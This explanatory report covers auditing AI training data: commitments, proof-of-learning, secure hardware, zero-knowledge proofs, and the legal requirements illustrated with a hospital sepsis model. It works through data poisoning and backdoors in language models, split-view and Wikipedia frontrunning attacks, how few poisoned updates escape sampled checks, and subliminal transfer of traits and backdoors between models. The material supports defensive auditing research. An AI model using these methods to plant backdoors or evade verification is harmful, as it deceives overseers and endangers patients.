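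A hash tree can leak data if there are few possible records, because the auditor could hash each one until the result matched the hash of a record in the tree. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

Proving that a record is absent from the training data is harder than proving that it is present. If the hashes are sorted, the developer can show that the missing hash would fall between two neighbouring ones. But this rules out only an exact copy, because the same document with one extra space has a completely different hash.

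A successful check proves that the record was in the list when the developer published the root. If someone relabelled the mild sepsis cases before then, every relabelled record will pass. The root also does not show which data a model was trained on, since a developer could publish the root of one dataset and train on another. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that developers commit to the dataset, the initial weights and the training specification together before training starts. The developer cannot then change what it committed to, but someone still has to check that it trained the model that way.

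### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly those bytes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents an industry standard for signing models. NVIDIA uses the standard to sign each model version, with one signature covering a manifest of every file's hash. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has run an experiment with the model-sharing site Kaggle that tied models to their authors' identities.

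Signing is less advanced for datasets than for models. In 2025, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* described signed datasets and trusted provenance as future steps. A 2025 SciPy talk proposed putting models and datasets in one manifest, so that a company could quickly find every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) offers compact fingerprints for comparing datasets without access to the data. There seem to be no public figures on how many training datasets had signatures in 2026.

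A full provenance record is a chain of signatures. In the hospital, the analyser would sign each result, and every later program would sign its output together with hashes of its input and code. The technician who changed a haemoglobin value from 132 to 13.2 would then leave a signed entry, and the data would keep their integrity.

A chain of signatures can't verify anything that happened before its first signature. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's blood in the tube, the analyser signs an accurate measurement of another patient's blood. If an attacker posts a comment on a web page, the crawler's signature proves only that the page contained the comment that day, so a poisoned document can have a flawless provenance record.

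### Re-running parts of training

An auditor could check that a model was trained on a given dataset by repeating the whole training run, but this would take as much computing as the original. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the auditor repeats only part of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapts the idea to a stricter problem, in which a dishonest developer may use any feasible amount of computing to support a false account of the data.

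The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order they were used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the developer's copy.

The two rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. The auditor therefore calculates

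(distance between the two results) / (average distance the two runs moved)

and accepts the segment if this ratio is below a tolerance. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the ratio is 0.01. The tolerance has to be larger than the ordinary hardware noise, or honest developers would fail. This also leaves room for any dishonest change that is smaller than the tolerance.

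Engineers can remove the noise by fixing the order of operations. *Verde* (2025) presents software that gives identical results on different hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability adds an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors. One common way of splitting larger models across processors is much harder to make repeatable, and existing fixes reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

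#### What Choi and colleagues could detect

The main experiments used a language model with 124 million parameters and 18 training segments. Suppose the auditor re-runs four segments chosen at random. If the developer used undeclared data in nine of the 18, the auditor has a 96% chance of picking at least one of those nine. If the developer used it in only one, the chance of picking that segment is 22%.

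Another test takes less computation and covers every segment. Models temporarily overfit to the text they have just seen, so a segment's declared data should have unusually low loss at the next checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data this way took about 1.3% as much computation as training. The test exposed invented checkpoints and data that the developer had declared but not used. It can't expose undeclared additions, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Large additions can cause an unusually big change in the weights, which the auditor can use to choose segments to re-run. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, including those that insert backdoors.

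A developer might also try to construct a false transcript that ends at the real model by choosing convenient starting weights or data order. Choi and colleagues prevent this by calculating the random seed from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data then changes both the starting weights and the order unpredictably. *SciCheck* (2026) similarly protects the auditor's choice of segments by drawing them with a random number that doesn't exist until after the developer has committed to the run, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

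#### Logging every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update in a signed log and replay about 1% of them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters split across two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long. They report that the system detects poisoning with near certainty, but in those tests they spread the undeclared data evenly through the run. If each update has a 1% chance of a replay, the chance of catching a developer depends on how many updates contain undeclared data:

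| Updates with undeclared data | Chance of replaying at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Four fully poisoned batches were enough to plant a strong backdoor in the Pythia experiments. An auditor who replayed a random 1% of training updates would miss all four 96% of the time, and would have to replay half of the updates to have a 94% chance of catching at least one.

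Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't forge or alter an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the log. This is an engineering assumption, and they mention a slower cryptographic alternative for anyone who doesn't accept it.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a processor and a graphics chip together, with signatures that can be traced to the manufacturers.

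*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to the training data of language models. Such datasets are usually too large for protected memory, so the program has to fetch records from an ordinary disk, in random order, while someone could be altering them. The system hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The combined hash should match the one for the declared dataset. On Intel and NVIDIA hardware, this added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

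An attestation shows that a genuine chip ran a particular program on data with a particular hash. Someone still has to read the program to learn what it does with the data. The auditor must also trust the chip makers and assume that nobody has tampered with the chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, along with attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Those exclusions are reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but a dishonest developer may own the data centre and have physical access to the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

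According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current systems also typically don't suit large-scale training of the most powerful models, because these models' weights take up several terabytes of memory. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method for older graphics chips without protection. It keeps the model and the random choices on a protected processor, sends the heavy calculations to the graphics chip, and rechecks a random sample of the results.

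### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. It relies on the fact that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B gives C. Doing the multiplication takes about a billion steps. But the auditor can pick a random column of numbers r and check whether

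A(Br) = Cr

which takes about 3 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, and p can have more than 70 digits. Real proof systems combine checks in this spirit with commitments that hide the numbers and stop the developer from changing them.

An auditor can check a proof of training quickly, but the developer needs much longer to produce it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves updates in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a property of the finished model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares these systems with others, including VFT for fine-tuning and VeriDP for differentially private training. The systems ran on different hardware, so their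 times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning update on one example | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| VFT | One fine-tuning update | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriDP | Correct clipping and noise for each example | 11 million parameters | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per example |
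| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on text the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Xia and colleagues note that proving a fine-tuning update takes about a thousand times as long as the update. Each proof takes 249 seconds, so proving one pass over 10,000 examples would take a processor 29 days, or 93 if it had to redo all the commitments every time. Checking each proof takes less than four seconds.

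If a proof like this is valid, the developer almost certainly followed the declared procedure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what its proof rules out: using records the rules don't allow, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the training settings. But fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and a proof of fine-tuning doesn't cover the data used to train that model. Most systems also replace the processor's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a close approximation of the real calculation.

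Liang and colleagues use the label "proof of training" for a proof that a fixed model reaches a certain score on text the auditor picked afterwards. The proof is useful evidence about the model, but the label can mislead because many different training sets could have produced the same score.

Training is easier to prove for simpler learners. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for XGBoost, a popular method for tables like the hospital's. Existing proofs follow every step of training, but *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) relies on how close the finished model is to the best one. Ridge regression shows why this can work. Its objective has a curvature of at least 2λ, so if the slope at the developer's weights has length g, those weights are within g/(2λ) of the only minimum. Calculating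 the slope takes one pass through the data, however long training took. A neural network can have many minima, and a small slope doesn't show which data led to the one it reached.

Nobody has yet proved a full pretraining run of a leading model this way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that doing so would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They argue that a different design, which commits to intermediate results during training and proves only random samples of them, would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost for a model with 405 billion parameters. These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist. They list 13 open problems and expect a prototype to take about three years.

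### Looking for poison in the records

All these proofs are designed to catch a developer who lies about the data. An honest developer can still collect bad records, commit to them, and prove that the model was trained on them.

| Fault | Would a hash tree reveal it? | Would a proof of training reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a record after the commitment | Yes, if the auditor checks that record | Yes, if training used the altered record and the proof covers that step |
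| The developer trains on undeclared records | No | Yes, if the proof covers that step |
| Doctors missed mild sepsis cases | No | No |
| An outsider's poisoned pages were in the crawl | No | No |

Finding missed diagnoses or an outsider's poison means examining the records themselves. The obvious way is to read a random sample. If a fraction η of the records are poisoned and an inspector recognises a poisoned record with probability s, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of m records is

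1 − (1 − sη)^m

Take 250 poisoned records, enough to plant a simple backdoor in the pretraining study, among 100 million:

| Chance of recognising a poisoned record | Chance of finding one in a sample of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 1.2% | 2.4 million |
| 10% | 0.25% | 12 million |

An inspector who spent a minute on each record would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to read a sample of 1.2 million. The sample would contain about three poisoned records. If the inspector wrongly flagged one harmless record in a thousand, there would also be 1,200 false alarms.

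The formula assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of recognising each poisoned record. If every poisoned record looks normal in the same way, s is zero and no sample is large enough to reveal them.

If an inspector who never misses a bad record finds none in a random sample of 10,000, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the dataset is bad. In a dataset of 100 million records, up to 30,000 could still be bad. Reading a sample is therefore much better suited to finding common faults, such as the relabelled sepsis cases, than rare ones.

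Provenance records can make poisoned records far easier to find. Suppose all 250 poisoned records came from one source that supplied a million records, and the auditor has reason to suspect that source. A random sample of 12,000 records from it has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned record.

#### Filters

A program can scan all 100 million records. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned records and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged record in 450 would be poisoned.

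The filter works well for cleaning the data, because the developer can delete everything it flags and lose only 0.1% of the text. The remaining 25 poisoned records are well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining study, though an attacker who inserted 2,500 would still have 250 left after filtering.

The filter is weaker as evidence for an auditor because the 90% comes from tests on known kinds of poison. Nobody knows the figure for a new kind, and an attacker with a copy of the filter can keep rewriting a document until it passes. Graf and colleagues' test with planted comments showed that ordinary quality filters offer little help.

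#### Attribution

Training-data attribution starts from something the model did and looks for the records responsible. One version uses the influence functions from robust statistics. If g is the gradient of the loss on the suspicious output and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on training record i, removing that record changes the loss on the output by about

(1/n) · gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

where H is the curvature of the training loss. The records with the highest scores are the ones that did most to make the output likely. If most of the poisoned records are among the top 10,000, a person can read those in about four weeks.

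Unlike a filter, which requires some idea of what bad data look like, attribution requires an example of bad behaviour, so it is most useful after an incident. It can't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has discovered, because there is no output to trace. The formula is also unreliable for large neural networks, where the loss is almost flat in many directions and H is therefore hard to invert. To confirm a result, the developer has to remove all the suspected records together and retrain.

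### Subliminal learning

Samples and filters work only if harmful records differ recognisably from harmless ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where the records apparently don't differ in this way, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to have a trait such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student began to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) says the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that other experiments found it in smaller open models.

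Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Both models start at weights θ₀. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount d.
2. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with the weights.
3. A training step of size α that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by about αJᵀJd.
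4. The dot product of that movement with d is α‖Jd‖², which is never negative.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and usually moves towards it. Lists of numbers can pass on the trait because the trait changes the same weights that produce the numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument fails.

#### Does it require the same starting model?

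*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that sharing them helps a great deal but isn't necessary. They used small models, mostly from the Pythia family, and measured how likely a student was to name the teacher's favourite animal. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without that preference.

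| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The runs covered many combinations of training settings, so these percentages don't show how often the effect would occur in practice. The typical effect between unrelated models was small, but one student whose starting weights and data order both differed from the teacher's gained 61 points. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA, so it can't be only an artefact of that method.

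*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless preferences.

#### What an inspector could see

In some models, much of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of lists with one drawn at random, matching how often each number appeared in the biased teacher's output. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with chat models, shuffling the numbers had destroyed the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

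A frequency is a property of the whole dataset, so reading the records one by one can't reveal it. If the number 482 appears in 1.2% of the lists instead of 1.0%, no list that contains it is wrong. The sampling formula doesn't help either, because s is zero for every record.

A test on the whole dataset might find the difference. With 10,000 lists, the gap between 1.0% and 1.2% is about two standard errors, which is too small to stand out if there are 1,000 numbers to compare. With 100,000 lists, the gap is more than six standard errors. But to know the normal frequencies, the auditor would need similar lists from the same model without the trait. The test also wouldn't show what the trait was.

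Other tests look inside a model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces subliminal learning to a single direction in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the data, the student acquired almost none of the teacher's trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes work on identifying the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset and on looking for the signal in a model's average internal response to a dataset.

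In on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use after pretraining, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only the probability of each possible next token. An auditor who read all the text would therefore see only the student's writing. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student this way too, with less training than the number lists required.

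It is more useful to know which model supplied the data or the probabilities, and whether that model shares an ancestor with the student. A signed provenance record could contain both facts, and the auditor could then test the teacher directly. But testing a teacher for bias may not show how much bias it will pass on. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less of the bias. To judge what a teacher might pass on, an auditor would also need a record of its training data.

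## What laws, standards and auditors require of data

Commitments, signed records and re-runs of training all need the developer's cooperation, so what an auditor can learn depends largely on what the developer is required to keep and show. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, usually against existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines.

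The main documents on data are the European Union's AI Act, which is law; the 2025 data security guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies, which is advice; and ISO/IEC 5259, a series of voluntary international standards on data quality. The table sorts their provisions by subject. The AI Act entries apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring and education.

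| Subject | EU AI Act | NSA guidance | ISO/IEC 5259 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Manage how data are collected and where they come from | Signed log of every change | Traceability |
| Quality | Relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and error-free as possible | Checks for wrong, missing and duplicate entries | Measures of accuracy, completeness, balance and more |
| Poisoning | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to it, where appropriate | Hashes, filters, anomaly detection, several models voting | No specific measures |
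| Drift | Consistent performance throughout the system's life | Monitor inputs and outputs, then retrain | Whether the data are up to date |
| Test data | Same quality rules as for training data | No overlap with training data | Same measures as for training data |
| Stability when training records change | No explicit provision | No explicit provision | No explicit provision |

None of the three sets a limit on β or a minimum number of poisoned records that a model must withstand.

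### The EU AI Act

The high-risk duties in the table come from Articles 10 and 15, and no provider has to meet them yet. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* puts medical devices in the later group, so a developer selling the sepsis model as a medical device would have until August 2028.

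The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, covers the data used to train a model, choose between versions and test it. Providers must manage the collection, labelling and cleaning of these data and look for biases and gaps. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary on the same page, which isn't legally binding, omits "to the best extent possible" and calls for data free of errors.

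No hospital could meet the requirement as the summary states it, if only because some blood samples come from the wrong patient. The binding text is more realistic but sets no maximum error rate, so a provider and an auditor could easily disagree about whether 300 missed diagnoses in 10,000 records are compatible with "the best extent possible".

Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure, which may be the most useful duty for the sepsis model. Its label records whether the ward's doctors diagnosed sepsis, which can differ from whether the patient had it. A provider who writes that down has a reason to look for missed cases.

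The article is weaker on integrity because it covers the origin of data but doesn't mention hashes, signatures or a log of individual changes. If a technician corrected a haemoglobin value without recording the change, the provider's compliance would depend on whether its procedures for cleaning data were still "appropriate".

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which differs from algorithmic stability. Poisoning falls under cybersecurity. Database access controls, a filter for suspicious records, and a vote certified to withstand 15 changes to the training data could all count as measures against poisoning, although they give very different protection.

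*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover insiders, since an employee who has permission to edit labels is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. The hospital had this problem when its doctors diagnosed sepsis only in patients the model flagged. It is unclear whether retraining once a year counts as continuing to learn. Even if it doesn't, Article 10 requires providers to check for biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

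#### The public summary of training content

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

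The Commission's template, published in July 2025, requires providers to name large public datasets and describe their other sources. For content collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by volume. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

This provenance rule is intended partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and it doesn't cover individual pages. If an attacker planted 250 documents on little-known websites, the summary probably wouldn't mention those sites, and if the documents were on a large site, the summary would show only the site's name.

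### Guidance on public datasets

Much of the NSA guidance covers ordinary computer security, such as encryption, access controls and a digital signature from whoever changes a record. It is more specific about public datasets and describes two attacks on them that need little skill.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are really lists of web addresses:

1. A curator publishes the addresses and captions of a very large number of images.
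2. Some of the websites close, and their domain names expire.
3. An attacker buys those names and puts different images at the same addresses.
4. Any developer who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images.

Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and could cost as little as $60 for the COYO-700M dataset. The list of addresses doesn't change, so the list's hash still matches. The agencies therefore advise curators to publish a hash of every image as well, so that developers can discard any that have changed.

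Frontrunning means tampering with a source just before it is copied into a dataset. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can get malicious edits into a snapshot before volunteers undo them. The guidance cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. Hashes don't prevent this, because the original snapshot already contains the bad edits. Wikipedia could defend against this by copying its pages in a random order or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

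Material crawled from the open web has no curator and no original version to compare with. The guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes attacks harder, but an operation that runs many sites, like the Pravda network, can publish the same material on all of them. The rule would also discard accurate information that only one site publishes.

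The guidance recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This should help against general degradation, but experiments by Souly and colleagues later in 2025 suggest that it does little against backdoors.

The agencies also encourage buyers to require a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". An honest developer could sign one for a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The agencies acknowledge that filtering at web scale is a best-effort exercise and that prescribing precise methods for it is currently impractical.

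### Standards for attacks, data quality and audits

In March 2025 NIST published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It divides data poisoning into availability attacks (which degrade the model's overall performance), targeted attacks and backdoor attacks. It also covers model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly. An audit of the data, however thorough, would not detect this.

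The taxonomy also distinguishes attackers by what they control. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can't choose the labels, so every poisoned record has a plausible label. If someone attacked the sepsis model this way, re-diagnosing the patients might reveal no errors. An auditor can use the taxonomy as a list of attacks to consider, but it doesn't include a pass-or-fail test for models.

ISO/IEC 5259 deals with data quality rather than attacks on data. Its first five parts, published in 2024 and 2025, cover terms, measures, management, processes and governance. Exact measures help because words like "complete" are ambiguous. A table with 90% of its values filled in can still have gaps in most of its records, so the standard measures the completeness of values and of records separately. Organisations decide for themselves what level is good enough, so following the standard doesn't guarantee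 good data.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards to accompany the AI Act. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) presents the work on Article 10. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. These standards could therefore do more than the article itself to settle how many errors are acceptable.

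Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* notes a common view that there is no clear standard for AI audits. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for auditing an organisation's AI management system, and Compact considers it valuable but narrow and not yet widely adopted. Even an excellent management system does not guarantee that a company's data is free of poisoned records.

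Norway's audit office worked with colleagues from Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to write a guide for government auditors, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. First published in 2020, the guide includes a list of questions for auditors about the data and the model's development and use. It draws on pilot audits, earlier audits of ordinary software and scientific findings, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

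The UK's National Audit Office warns in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that public bodies may adopt a model without understanding how to maintain it. Auditors need to understand machine learning, common programming languages and cloud services. The office had so far found few machine-learning models making decisions in the bodies it audits, so it had little practical experience to draw on.

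### The American accord

The most prominent US commitment to outside audits is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement between President Trump and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI. The agreement calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee, but it creates no new legal requirements.

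Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They are also to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time could therefore start a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

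It is not clear whether the auditors will examine data. The long passages of the accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) don't mention training data, provenance or poisoning. The auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", so a company could reasonably include checks on its training data, but could also leave them out.

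Some data faults would be hard to rule out. Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the scoring function during training, which could have affected alignment. An auditor checking whether the training controls worked would have good reason to look for such errors, but would need the training logs to find them.

### Access to data, code and logs

Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, will have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires. They will be able to see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

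The European Union's AI Act requires fairly detailed documentation, including the provenance of the datasets, the labelling and cleaning methods, and signed test reports. Authorities can also request the logs a system generates automatically in use. But the Act doesn't clearly entitle them to the checkpoints and training logs they would need to re-run part of the training. An authority that suspected a developer of misreporting its data might therefore have the declared files but no way to confirm that the developer had used them.

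The restriction on source code also matters, because an authority without the code can't do any training runs. Kim and Barber proved that even unlimited runs on limited data reveal little about a learner's stability. This is a good reason to consider checks on the data alone insufficient for judging how a model would react to poisoned records.

Private auditors have only the access that the developer or a contract gives them. The NSA guidance encourages buyers to require certificates and review a provider's security claims, but it doesn't oblige the provider to give them access to its files. A hospital buying a sepsis model before August 2028 should therefore use the contract to require the evidence it wants.

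### What audits have found

Published audits have found serious faults, though the auditors had very different levels of access. INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* describes a framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit developed in 2021, with norms for governance, privacy, data and the model. When the court applied it to nine government algorithms in 2022, six failed to meet basic requirements. One agency had outsourced an algorithm that judged the quality of passport photographs and couldn't itself verify that the algorithm worked properly. The court can legally obtain government records, but this power is less useful if the agency doesn't have the evidence.

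In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They had its inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. The algorithm predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The fault was in assuming that costs measured need, and it could have arisen even if every cost record was accurate. Article 10 requires providers to examine such assumptions about what their data measure.

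In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital without using its training data. The developer, Epic, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. The researchers could show from the hospital's own records that the model performed badly there, but not how much of the gap came from Epic's training data, its definition of sepsis or differences between hospitals.

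Outsiders can search a training dataset for illegal material only if they have access to it. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion images used to train image generators, and found 3,226 entries that it suspected of being child sexual abuse material. It used automated classifiers and matched hashes against databases of known material. Only about one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any. The curators withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

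None of these four audits was designed to find deliberate poisoning, so they say little about how common it is.

### Auditing the sepsis model

The table applies the EU's provisions to the hospital's model, stage by stage. Some of the evidence goes beyond what the Act explicitly requires, so the hospital would have to ask for it in a contract.

| Stage and provision | Possible fault | Evidence to request | What remains unknown |
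|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: Article 10, origin of data | Wrong patient's blood, or drip fluid in the sample | Repeat samples, earlier results for the same patients, error reports | Errors that produced plausible results |
| Labelling: Article 10, labelling and assumptions | Doctors missed mild sepsis | Blind re-diagnosis of 150 random patients | Cases that the reviewers also miss |
| Filtering: Article 10, data preparation | Wrong units, or missing tests stored as zeros | Processing code, its change history, and raw and processed values for the same patients | Faults already in the raw values |
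| Splitting: Article 10, quality of test data | The same patient in both training and test sets | Patient identifiers for both sets, and a search for near-copies | Patients registered under two identities |
| Training: Article 15, data poisoning | Undeclared or poisoned records | Signed commitment to the data, checkpoints, and a re-run of some segments | Small additions in other segments, and poison in the declared data |
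| Testing: Article 15, declared accuracy | Repeated use of one test set, or shared label errors | List of every version tested, and results on newly diagnosed patients | Behaviour on rare triggers and in small groups |
| Use: Article 15, consistent performance | A change in patients, units or diagnoses | Flag rates, counts of missing inputs, and confirmed diagnoses | Changes in the meaning of the labels, until new diagnoses arrive |

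Re-diagnosing 150 patients is a good place to start. Doctors can do it from the patients' notes without help from engineers, and if 3% of the labels are wrong, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Re-running segments is much more demanding and mainly guards against a dishonest developer, so a hospital that trains its own model can probably leave it until last.

Evidence for different stages can also conflict. If the re-diagnosis finds no label errors but the model misses many cases on the ward, the training data may have come from different kinds of patients, or the filtering code may treat new records differently. The auditor can test the second explanation by running one patient's raw results through both versions of the code and comparing the outputs.

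### Auditing the data or the finished model

The best argument for auditing the data is that a test of the model covers only the situations someone thought to include. A backdoor's trigger may be visible in the training file even if nobody would think to test for it. An auditor who finds 50 records with the same unusual entry, all relabelled "no sepsis" from one account, doesn't have to guess the trigger. The developer can also remove those records before training other models on the file.

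The best argument for testing the model is that its behaviour affects patients, whatever its training data look like. The same data can produce different behaviour with a different learning algorithm, and later training can weaken a backdoor. Data can also look harmless when they aren't, as the lists of numbers did in experiments on subliminal learning. A hospital can also test a model on its own patients without the developer's permission.

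The better approach depends on how often the fault affects ordinary patients. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 1,000 newly and carefully diagnosed patients, of whom 70 have sepsis. A model with 90% sensitivity should miss about 7 of them, while one that had learned to ignore mild sepsis would miss about 30. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. The test would reveal it whether the cause was bad labels, a coding error or a poor choice of learner, so testing the model is the better first step for common faults.

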